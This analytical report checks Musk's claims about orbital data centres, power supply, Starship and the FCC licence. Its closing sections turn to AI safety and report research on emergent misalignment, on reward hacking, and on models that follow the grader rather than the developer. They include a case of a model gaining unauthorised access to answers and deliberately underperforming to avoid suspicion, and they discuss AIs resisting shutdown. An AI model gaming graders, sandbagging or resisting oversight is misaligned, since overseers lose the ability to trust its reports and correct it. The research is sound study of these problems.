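Two other estimates include infrastructure but apparently not chips. According to *Crunching the numbers*, an online calculator built by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, puts the cost of a gigawatt on the ground at $15.9 billion over five years. Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* gives $42.4 billion for the same gigawatt in orbit, 2.7 times as much. McCalip's ground total is too small to include the chips, since Forethought budgets $25.6 billion per gigawatt for computers alone. Adding $25.6 billion to both estimates lowers the ratio to 1.6.

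The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost excluding computers at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. It treats Nvidia's guidance of about $100 per watt for future systems as a sign that costs on the ground are catching up with those in orbit. But a company that launches those systems has to buy the same chips, so their price reduces orbit's premium as a percentage but leaves it at $58 per watt.

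Of the models that include chips, Nishball and colleagues' has the highest costs for orbit. They estimate that a B300 GPU costs $8.64 an hour in orbit, or $10.91 after adding spare GPUs and downtime from radiation, compared with $2.49 on the ground. They also estimate the cost of generating tokens, which is Musk's measure. A billion tokens from the DeepSeek R1 model cost $590 in orbit and $135 on the ground. They expect the costs to meet around 2040. In a scenario they named after Musk, where data centres on the ground become much harder to build and TeraFab succeeds, the costs come close by the early 2030s.

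BCG modelled 20 years of costs and found that computing in orbit is 2.5 to 3 times as expensive as on the ground today. It expects the ratio to fall to about 1.5 within a decade, and to between 1.1 and 1.2 if Starship delivers its full savings.

Forethought's model is the most favourable to Musk of the three. It compares the cost of a gigawatt over five years in three ground scenarios and three orbital ones. With launches at $250 per kilogram, orbit is more expensive than a data centre on the grid. At $100 it is slightly cheaper, and at $50 about a fifth cheaper, though those two scenarios also assume lighter equipment.

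| Estimate | What it counts | Ground | Orbit | Orbit ÷ ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feilden and colleagues | 40 MW for 10 years, without computers | $167 million | $8.2 million | 0.05 |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, at $200/kg | Electricity against launch, per kW per year | $570–3,000 | $810 | 0.3–1.4 |
| McCalip's calculator | 1 GW for 5 years, apparently without chips | $15.9 billion | $42.4 billion | 2.7 |
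| The Futurum Group | Cost per watt before computers | $17 | $75 | 4.4 |
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | Everything, per GPU-hour | $2.49 | $10.91 | 4.4 |
| BCG, today | Everything, per MW for 20 years | $230–300 million | $660–750 million | 2.5–3 |
| Forethought, at $250/kg | Everything, 1 GW for 5 years | $37.6 billion | $48.2 billion | 1.3 |
| Forethought, at $100/kg | Same | $37.6 billion | $35.0 billion | 0.9 |
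| Forethought, at $50/kg | Same | $37.6 billion | $30.3 billion | 0.8 |

### Why the models disagree

The two models give similar costs on the ground. Without computers, Forethought's grid-connected data centre costs $12 per watt over five years, close to the $13 from Nishball and colleagues' figures. In orbit, Forethought's scenario with launch at $100 per kilogram comes to about $9 per watt without computers, while Nishball and colleagues' satellite costs about $100 per watt at 2026 prices. Forethought's scenario assumes a future in which each Starship flies about ten times, so the dispute is mainly over how soon costs can fall that far.

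Mass matters almost as much as the launch price. *Orbital Data Centers*, by Slava Turyshev of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses a benchmark of $10 to $40 per watt for infrastructure on the ground. To match it, a satellite with a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. At the 70 watts per kilogram published for AI1, the limit would be $700 to $2,800. TeleSemana's *Starmind ya tiene chip de NVIDIA y fecha de lanzamiento* (2026) notes that SpaceX has not published a mass breakdown or explained what its figure includes. If the figure leaves out some of the equipment, much of this advantage disappears.

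Failures add a lot to the cost of computing in orbit because the computers are so expensive. BCG estimates that GPUs account for about half the cost in orbit, or $330 million to $375 million per megawatt, which is more than its estimate of the total cost on the ground. In its main scenario for the next decade, computing in orbit costs 1.8 times as much as on the ground with a 30% failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10% rate.

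Forethought accounts for its 9% annual loss of chips by buying about 40% more launches and non-chip hardware, but it assumes the same spending on computers in orbit as on the ground. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, if orbit needed 10% more computers, the extra $2.6 billion would cancel its whole cost advantage over the grid.

The cost of computing in orbit also depends on how long satellites last and the cost of financing them. Nishball and colleagues spread a satellite's cost over five years, rising to ten from 2032 as they assume robots will learn to make repairs. They also assume that investors will at first want a return of 15% a year on orbital computing, compared with 10.3% on the ground. The higher return alone raises the cost of the same computers from about $1.80 to $2.00 an hour.

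### What would make Musk right by February 2029

Under Nishball and colleagues' 2026 assumptions, computing in orbit would cost more than computing on the ground even if launches and satellites were free. The computers cost $2.00 an hour, and Nishball and colleagues add 26% for spares and downtime. That brings the cost to about $2.52 an hour, compared with $2.49 on the ground.

Under more favourable assumptions, SpaceX could spend about $7.50 per watt on the satellite and its launch and still match the cost of computing on the ground. These assumptions are that investors accept the same return as on the ground, that chips in orbit are as reliable as chips technicians can replace, and that operating costs fall to $0.15 an hour, which Nishball and colleagues expect only in the mid-2030s. If spares and downtime stayed at their 2026 levels, SpaceX would have to spend less than 50 cents per watt.

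For Musk to be right on that basis, all of this would have to be roughly true by February 2029:

- Launches cost SpaceX about $100 per kilogram, so both stages of Starship fly around ten times each.
- AI1 or its successor really delivers 70 watts per kilogram with all its equipment on board.
- The satellite without its computers costs about $6 per watt, an eighth of Nishball and colleagues' 2026 figure. For AI1 that is around $700,000.
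- Chips in orbit need few more spares than chips on the ground and keep working for five years.
- Investors treat orbital computing as no riskier than an ordinary data centre.

More expensive data centres on the ground would make this easier. If they cost $20 per watt to build instead of the $12.50 in Nishball and colleagues' model, SpaceX could spend about $11 per watt. Cutting launch prices below $100 per kilogram would save at most $1.40 per watt, because that is all AI1's launch costs at that price.

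Musk's deadline looks several years too early. None of the models that estimate a date has computing in orbit becoming cheaper than on the ground by then. The closest estimate is from Forethought, which thought in May 2026 that orbital data centres could compete within three to five years if Starship stayed on track, which means May 2029 at the earliest. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect launch prices to reach $200 per kilogram only around 2035. They assume that prices keep falling by 20% each time SpaceX doubles the total mass it has launched, in which case reaching $200 would take about 1,800 Starship flights and reaching $100 about 16,000. They also estimate that reusing each part of Starship ten times could bring SpaceX's own cost down to $60 per kilogram, so prices could fall faster.

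These models take Starship's flight rate and SpaceX's cost of building a satellite as inputs, so they can't predict either. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) leaves a full comparison, including the revenue each kind of data centre would earn, to future work. SpaceX plans to start deploying thousands of satellites in late 2027 at the earliest, so the oldest would be little more than a year old at the deadline in February 2029. Anyone who calculated the cost of a token in orbit then would still have to guess how many of the chips would last five years.

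## What has been built since February 2026: power plants, chips, rockets and satellites

Ten months after the interview, Musk's account of the electricity shortage fits the evidence better for single sites than for the United States or the world. His forecast that chips would pile up by the end of 2026 without electricity to run them looks wrong for the industry overall. Starship has reached orbit, and SpaceX has caught a returning ship for the first time. SpaceX also has a licence for a million Starmind satellites but has not yet put one into service.

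### Electricity supply

Musk told Patel that electricity output outside China was "more or less flat", with maybe a slight increase. According to the energy research group Ember, world demand rose by 1,172 terawatt-hours in 2024, of which China accounted for 623. Demand in the rest of the world therefore rose by 549 terawatt-hours, or between 2 and 3%. That is slower than the growth in chips, but the increase equals about 63 GW of continuous power, more than twice Patel's estimate for all the AI computing in the world.

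Musk was right that the United States uses about 500 GW on average. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American power plants generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 490 GW.

Musk was wrong that peak US production is "over 1,000 gigawatts". The highest hourly demand on record before the interview was about 759 GW, in July 2025. American power plants have a combined capacity of over 1,000 GW, but they never all run at once, because some are down for repairs and solar farms produce nothing after dark.

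This weakens his argument that robots and cars could draw an extra 500 GW by charging at night. The grid has supplied about 270 GW more than its average. Demand is below average at night, so the spare capacity then is somewhat larger than 270 GW, but probably not 500 GW.

### Gas turbines

A company that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant, usually with gas turbines. Musk said these were sold out through 2030. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that dominate the market for large turbines, ended 2025 with 83 GW of orders and reservations. Customers can drop reservations more easily than orders. The company planned to build about 20 GW a year from mid-2026 and 24 GW a year by 2028, so building all 83 GW would take until sometime in 2029. Musk's date was about a year later than that, but the order book was still growing.

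Musk blamed the delay on the blades and vanes inside the turbines, and said a buyer could get every other part 12 to 18 months sooner. This is plausible, because the hottest blades are nickel alloy castings that few foundries can make, and some of those foundries also supply jet engine makers. He thought SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make blades themselves.

The backlog is worst for the largest turbines. Data centre builders can also combine many small turbines, piston engines or fuel cells, which usually costs more per unit of electricity but gets them power sooner.

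### How xAI powered Colossus 2

xAI did this for Colossus 2, its second large data centre in Memphis. Musk's account of the power plant is right in outline but leaves out much of the dispute over permits.

At its first site in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines before it had air pollution permits for them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted as many as 35. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15.

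For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines on the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Mississippi's regulators treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. The move got xAI its power sooner, but the dispute over its turbines continued. Later in February, after the interview, lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that they intended to sue over 27 of the turbines. In March the state's permit board approved 41 permanent ones.

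Musk described the result as a gigawatt of power. The research group Epoch AI, which studies data centres in satellite images, judged in January 2026 that Colossus 2 did not yet have enough cooling to run a gigawatt of computers.

Colossus 2 supports Musk's complaint that power on the ground is slow and hard to get. It also shows that a determined company can get it within a year or two, sooner than SpaceX plans to deploy its first thousands of satellites.

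### Did chips pile up?

Musk predicted that towards the end of 2026, companies with large clusters would have chips "piling up" that they could not turn on. Microsoft already had this problem in late 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was now a shortage of buildings with power, rather than of chips, and that he had chips he could not plug in. Musk's forecast went further, because he expected total chip output to exceed the ability to run the chips.

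Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how much power the new chips need. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company expected to ship 20 million GPUs of its two latest generations by the end of 2026. Nvidia was by then counting the two chips in each GB300 separately, so this is about 10 million GPUs by Musk's way of counting. At his figure of 330,000 per gigawatt, they need

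10,000,000 ÷ 330,000 ≈ 30 GW,

or around 15 GW a year over two years. Google and others make AI chips too, but the total is still likely to be well below the 63 GW by which electricity use outside China grew in 2024. Much of that growth went to homes, factories and air conditioning, and little of it was available at a site where someone wanted a gigawatt. The shortage is mainly one of connections, turbines and finished buildings, which can leave one company with idle chips while another is still waiting for its order.

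With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast looks right for some companies and wrong for the industry. This is tentative, because companies do not publish how many chips they own but cannot power. SemiAnalysis, in its study of orbital costs, expected chips to run short before power over the next few years. Musk was also acting like a buyer short of chips. He said Tesla had secured all the production it could, and that he had offered to guarantee purchases if TSMC, Samsung and Micron built factories faster. If chips were piling up across the industry, buyers would be delaying deliveries and chipmakers would be losing orders.

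### Starship's flights

SpaceX flew Starship four times between the interview and early December. The 14th test flight, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit. It released 26 Starlink V3 internet satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026), but SpaceX cut the flight short after one of the ship's engines shut down early during the climb.

On the next flight, on 13 November, SpaceX planned for the first time to catch both stages with the launch tower's mechanical arms. It called off the booster catch for safety reasons, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026), and diverted the booster to the Gulf of Mexico. EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) reported that the booster exploded before reaching the water. The ship released another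 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. The tower caught it after 22.5 hours, the first time SpaceX had recovered a ship that way, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

Catching the ship whole after it returns from orbit lets engineers inspect its heat shield, which Musk named as the biggest remaining problem. They can't yet tell how many flights the shield will survive, because no ship has flown twice.

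Boosters have a longer but less recent record. Boyle notes that SpaceX had caught three before November, the last in March 2025. It flew two of them again, and the shorter gap between launches was 131 days.

| | Record by early December 2026 | Needed for 100 GW a year on Musk's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Starship flights a year | 4 | 10,000 |
| Launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared | About 145 | 10,000 |
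| Shortest time between two flights of the same vehicle | 131 days (booster) | About 30 hours (ship) |
| Most flights by one ship | 1 | Hundreds, with a fleet of about 30 |

The 145 launches in Canales's count match the sum of three annual limits: 25 from SpaceX's base in Texas, 44 from Launch Complex 39A at Kennedy Space Center and 76 from Space Launch Complex 37 at Cape Canaveral. KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* covered the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) decision on Kennedy. The limits come from environmental reviews, and the FAA also has to license the flights. SpaceX is still far below 145 launches a year, so the limits don't constrain it today, but Musk's 10,000 would require a total limit about 70 times as high.

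Starship's payloads are still small relative to the plan. If the November flight had carried 26 AI1 satellites instead of Starlinks, it would have put about 3 megawatts of computing into orbit. Matching one gigawatt on the ground would take about 320 such flights, or about 170 if each carried a full load of 100 tons (about 50 satellites).

### The share sale and the first satellite design

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to a photo caption in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), the shares had fallen sharply from their highs by 4 August, when the company was due to publish its first results since the sale. The sale funds orbital computing, but also Starlink, Starship and AI computing on the ground.

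In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, SpaceX says the orbital plan would require "thousands of launches per year", which is consistent with the 10,000 flights that Musk and Patel discussed. SpaceX also warns of the plan's risks, though such warnings are standard and it would have included some even if it were confident. But investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so it is better evidence than an interview of what the company is willing to defend.

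SpaceX presented AI1 in the same month as the share sale. Nvidia has since announced a computer for orbit called Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia also uses the name Kyber for a dense rack of GPUs that it planned to sell to data centres on the ground from 2027. Nvidia's involvement makes the plan more credible because SpaceX can fly a satellite without waiting for its own chips. But an announcement is weaker evidence than an order, and a computer that works in a laboratory may still fail after two years in orbit.

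### The licence for a million satellites

On 25 November 2026 the FCC authorised SpaceX to operate up to a million Starmind satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX had revealed the plan in January (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*), so the decision took about ten months. That is less than the year Musk said a utility needs just to study a connection, which supports his claim that permission is easier to get in space.

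CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that the FCC let SpaceX use two bands of radio frequencies, but only for backup and emergency control of the satellites. SpaceX has to stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, and cannot complain if others interfere with it. The downlink band is half as wide as the one SpaceX applied for, which the FCC described in its earlier notice. These restrictions should not limit the computing, because lasers are meant to carry the data.

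The limits on altitude matter more. The order lists six altitude bands, and GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two below 600 kilometres. SpaceX can't deploy satellites in the other four, which start at 686 kilometres or higher, until it submits a final debris plan and gets its licence modified.

The FCC normally requires a dead satellite in this region to burn up in the atmosphere within five years. Air drag brings satellites down quickly at 500 kilometres and very slowly at 1,000. SpaceX asked for the option of moving some of its higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC put off its decision.

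SpaceX could not yet deploy any of the 998,240 satellites in the sample layout it filed in March, because they would all orbit above 600 kilometres, but it can start in the lower altitude bands. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, writes that the first satellites would fly just below some Canadian ones.

SpaceX also has to meet four deadlines to keep the licence. A satellite counts towards them only once it is working in its assigned orbit. The last column of the table assumes that every satellite is an AI1 running at its average load of 120 kilowatts, although SpaceX told the FCC that it plans to use several designs.

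| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Computing power if all were AI1s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kilowatts |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

The licence's deadlines are far looser than Musk's, so SpaceX could miss all of his dates and still comply. He expects SpaceX to be launching a few hundred gigawatts a year by February 2031, nearly three years before the licence requires a single working satellite.

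Even so, the second deadline is demanding. At about two tons each, 100,000 AI1s would weigh 200,000 tons and need 2,000 Starship launches carrying 100 tons apiece. SpaceX could fly about 1,300 times between now and November 2035 if it used all 145 approved launches every year, and those flights could carry nothing else. To meet the deadline, it would need bigger payloads, lighter satellites or more launch approvals. Newsweek notes that SpaceX originally sought 42,000 Starlink satellites and has a little over 11,000 in orbit, seven years after it began launching them in bulk.

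Other satellite operators, astronomers and environmental groups objected to the plan. CircleID lists the operators Amazon Leo and Viasat among the opponents, whose concerns included radio interference and crowded orbits. The American Astronomical Society said the decision would undermine federal investment in observatories. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 metres, wider than most airliners. Large satellites in high orbits stay sunlit for longer after dusk. Astronomers also worry that infrared telescopes could detect the heat the computers give off, according to GeekRadar.

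The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a review of how so many launches and re-entries would affect the atmosphere. If satellites last five years, keeping a million in service means replacing 200,000 a year. If all the old ones burned up in the atmosphere, that would be about 550 satellites, or over 1,000 tons, a day. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, accused the FCC of ignoring such atmospheric effects.

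The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, not that these fears were groundless, Smith reports. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted by Newsweek, warned that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. If 1% of a million satellites failed, there would be 10,000 of them.

The licence removes one obstacle to the orbital plan. The FCC was deciding about radio frequencies and debris, so the licence is not evidence that the satellites will work, that SpaceX can afford them or that anyone will rent their chips. Better evidence will come from the reports SpaceX must make twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has taken out of service. According to GeekRadar, the order also requires SpaceX to report how often operators had to act to avoid a collision.

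The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies, five of them American, with plans to compute in orbit. Smith notes that the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's. Chinese state media said earlier in 2026 that China planned to launch AI data centres within five years.

### Factories for chips and solar cells

Musk's goal for 2030 needs 100 GW of chips and 100 GW of solar cells a year, and existing American factories cannot supply either.

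In the interview, Musk said that even the small trial factory for TeraFab was not finished and he did not yet know how to build a chip factory. He launched the project publicly in Austin in March 2026, and Intel joined in April. Intel brings the manufacturing experience that Tesla and SpaceX lack, which partly answers Patel's objection that a newcomer could not do without the process knowledge of Taiwan's engineers.

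The schedule is still a problem. Musk told Patel that TSMC and Samsung take five years from starting a factory to producing in volume with few defects. At that pace, a full-size TeraFab begun in March 2026 would get there in 2031, after his deadline. He hopes to be faster by using conventional machines in unconventional ways, but he also wants over a million wafers a month from a company with no experience making them. SpaceX can launch its first satellites with Nvidia's chips, so a late TeraFab would limit how fast the constellation grows but wouldn't delay its start.

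Musk may find solar cells easier, since they are a more familiar product. He said that Tesla and SpaceX both had a mandate to reach 100 GW a year, but did not make clear whether that was a joint target or one for each company. He called American solar production "pitiful", which is fair for cells, since American factories could make only a few gigawatts of them a year in 2025. The factories could assemble more than 50 GW of panels a year, but mostly from cells made abroad.

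In March 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla was seeking to buy $2.9 billion of solar manufacturing equipment from Chinese suppliers. Purchases on that scale would be a serious start, but they would also leave the American factories dependent on Chinese machines and on the Chinese government's willingness to allow their export.

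## Musk's plan for safe AI, tested by argument and experiment

Musk does not expect people to control the AI that these power plants, rockets and chips would support. He wants to give it the goal of understanding the universe, which he thinks would lead it to keep humans around. He is right that nobody has a proven way to control an AI far more capable than its makers. But an AI could be intensely curious about the universe and still have no use for people, and rewarding correct answers does not by itself make a model honest. Experiments give more support to his narrower claim that training an AI to deceive in one area can make it behave badly in others.

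### The argument in steps

Musk gave the argument in pieces while Patel questioned him. In order, it runs as follows:

1. AI will become vastly more intelligent than people, who will have 1% of all intelligence or less and will not be in charge.
2. What happens to people will then depend on what the AI values.
3. xAI should therefore give Grok the company's own mission, to understand the universe.
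4. An AI with that goal has to seek truth, because a deluded AI would only think it understood.
5. It also has to preserve and spread intelligence, and probably consciousness, because there is no understanding without them.
6. It will be curious about where humanity goes next, and will find people more interesting than rocks.
7. It will therefore keep humanity and help it expand.

Musk called these probabilities, not certainties, and allowed that Grok might not stick to its mission.

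He has been inconsistent about how much the last step matters to him. He told Patel that he was "very pro-human", but also that it would be good for intelligence to survive, "ideally" including human intelligence. In October 2026 he went further and suggested that humanity could count itself a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In a December podcast he refused to reduce people to a bootloader.

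### Will people lose control?

Musk infers who will be in charge from AI's share of intelligence, but greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Shareholders control companies whose engineers understand the products far better than they do. Shareholders keep that control because courts enforce their rights and because the engineers need wages, suppliers and customers. Musk's companies plan to build factories, robots and power plants, and an AI that ran its own would not need wages, suppliers or customers. His forecast is reasonable if those plans succeed and the AI pursues goals of its own.

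He still held to it in July 2026, when he told The Economist that he doubted humans would be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI*, a summary posted by a forum user, SmokingJoe (2026). According to the summary, he also said that he had once put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20% and that AI's momentum is inexorable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, credits Musk with admitting that people would lose control of AI, but objects that he still plans to build it. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence. Bensinger argued that people can call for an international ban on developing superintelligence, rather than only hope the AI will find them worth bringing along.

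This objection applies to Musk's plan, not to his forecast that nobody could control such an AI. If he is right, that would be a reason not to build it. Whether governments could agree on a ban is a separate question. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. By September 2026, the industry was divided over even a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

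Musk has used the same forecast as a reason to hurry. In August he told employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that uncontrollable AI was inevitable and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cited a report in The Information for these remarks and called Musk's argument senseless, because it shouldn't matter who builds an AI that nobody can control.

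It could matter, though, if the first such AI kept the values its makers gave it and shaped everything after it. The case for hurrying then depends entirely on xAI having better values to give than its rivals and knowing how to make an AI keep them.

### Would a curious AI keep people?

Patel told Musk that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed like three separate goals. He said that humans try to understand the universe but don't expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them.

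The chimpanzee example weakens Musk's argument. About a million chimpanzees lived in Africa around 1900, and fewer than 300,000 do now, mostly because people wanted the forest for other uses. Curiosity sometimes harmed them too, as when scientists caged chimpanzees and infected them with diseases to learn from them. The US National Institutes of Health stopped funding such work only in 2015. At best, the comparison suggests that humans would live in a reserve, whereas Musk's argument is supposed to lead to an expanding civilisation.

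Musk then argued that humans are more interesting than rocks, which is why he finds Mars duller than Earth. Patel replied that an AI could turn people into something even more interesting. Mowshowitz makes the same objection in general terms. He argues that an AI that pursues a goal hard looks for the best option available, so humans would have to be more interesting than everything else it could make with the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than rocks.

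Musk's better argument was that the AI would gain little by getting rid of humanity. It would get a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, he said, and lose all the information in how people might develop. The gain really would be tiny for an AI that had spread through the solar system, since Earth catches so little of the Sun's energy. It would be much larger at the start, when the AI would first be able to push people aside, because all of its mines, factories and power plants would be on Earth and competing with people for land and electricity.

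Mowshowitz adds that robots don't have to be identical, so an AI that wanted variety could design a million kinds. If it wanted to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to find would be "nowhere". He also asks why Musk's goal of understanding the universe would escape instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Pursuing that goal would take telescopes, particle accelerators and a lot of computing. The value of the information humanity provides is also too small to support Musk's argument, because an AI might get most of it by observing a few thousand people.

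Musk later gave an example that supports the same point. According to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), a report on the December podcast by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he guessed that aliens ignore us because we are too primitive. He compared them to people who sail past an island of chimpanzees, take one look and leave. The sailors don't harm the chimpanzees, but they don't stay curious about them for long.

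He also argued that civilisation should keep humans as a backup, because they have lasted a long time on Earth and nobody has tested whether a digital superintelligence is reliable over the long run. This is more convincing than the argument from interest because it gives the AI something to gain from keeping people. But the argument would weaken as the AI proved reliable, and a backup population would not need to be large or free.

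When Patel asked why Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk said "if you try, it's better than not trying". He also said he would tell Grok, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." Mowshowitz calls this "profoundly unserious". If xAI can reliably make Grok care about something, it could make Grok care about people directly rather than through curiosity. Otherwise, it has no reason to expect Grok to adopt the mission of understanding the universe.

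If xAI is going to build the AI whatever happens, trying to give it this goal is better than not trying, but that doesn't show the goal is the best one to try. Alternatives include training an AI to accept correction from people, or waiting until someone knows how to instil a goal at all. Patel suggested another, a civilisation in which many kinds of intelligence get along without one side holding 99% of the control.

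### Truth-seeking, lying and HAL

Patel objected to step 4 that some scientists were rigorous about physics while working for the Nazis or the Soviet Union. Musk answered that people trapped in such a system will do their physics inside it. In explaining their conduct this way, he conceded the objection, because they sought the truth about rockets and the rockets still served bad ends. A person or an AI can learn how the world works without learning what to do with that knowledge.

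Conversely, Musk thinks a company that makes its AI "politically correct" can "make it go insane and do terrible things". By "politically correct" he means that the AI says things it doesn't believe or holds contradictory axioms.

His example was HAL, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's telling, HAL was ordered to take the crew to an alien monolith but not let them know what it was, so it decided to take them there dead. Musk thinks Arthur C. Clarke meant that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson, that the AI did what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted.

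Clarke's novel gives Musk some support. It blames HAL's breakdown on the conflict between HAL's purpose of reporting accurately and its orders to hide the truth from the two astronauts who are awake. But HAL turns to murder when they plan to disconnect it, so the story is also about an AI that resists being switched off, a problem that truthfulness alone would not solve.

Researchers have run experiments close to the one Musk imagines. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered ordinary requests for code with code that had a security hole, without mentioning the hole. On eight questions they had selected, all unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to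 these questions.

They also ran a control that used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour disappeared. Since the code was the same in both cases, the misbehaviour seems to have come from the deception, or from the ill intent that the examples implied.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues came even closer to training a model to say false things. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

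These results give Musk's warning some support, because they show that a model that learns to mislead people about their health can become hostile in general. They don't show that political correctness has this effect. Before the experiment, GPT-4o had been through the kind of safety training Musk complains about, and it gave no hostile answers to the eight questions. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok, which Musk wanted to be less politically correct than its rivals, called itself "MechaHitler" on X in July 2025.

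### Is reality the best verifier?

Patel then moved from politics to how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a program called a verifier or grader decides whether an attempt earns a reward. Models find ways to get the reward without doing the work, such as deleting the test their code was supposed to pass, which is called reward hacking. People can often catch it today, but Patel worried about a future model that designs a rocket engine no human can check.

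Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier". He said future models will train against physical tests, and that physics is "the one thing you can't fool". Patel answered that a model can satisfy the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it did. Musk said that humans fool each other all the time, which is true but doesn't make the problem smaller.

Musk is partly right. Although a model can delete a software test, it can't make a badly designed engine run. If the reward depends on a real firing on a test stand, even a model that pursues only the reward has to design an engine that fires.

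But a physical test measures only what the testers thought to measure, under the conditions they chose. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years by selling diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it ran. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

Physical experiments can't test many of the things people want from AI, such as whether a model gave honest legal advice, or whether it left out a plan's drawback because its user wanted to hear good news. Tests against reality can also be slow. A flaw in an engine might appear only on its fiftieth flight, long after the training run that rewarded the design.

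A model can do well on a task and mislead people about it, as one recent case shows. Anthropic documented that its model Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the case as evidence that models already reason about whoever grades them.

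### What models do when they think the grader wants something else

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers intend or what the grader rewards. This is hard to measure because the two usually coincide. A model that has learned only to get high grades will still behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

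They separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave very differently.

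They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe it or might recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 did treat such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the style the users preferred.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

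| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded and very dishonest when it believed that dishonesty would be. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in morally neutral choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, its choices changed comparatively little. The training therefore seems to have made it more sensitive to graders in particular, though the strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

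They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader moved its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

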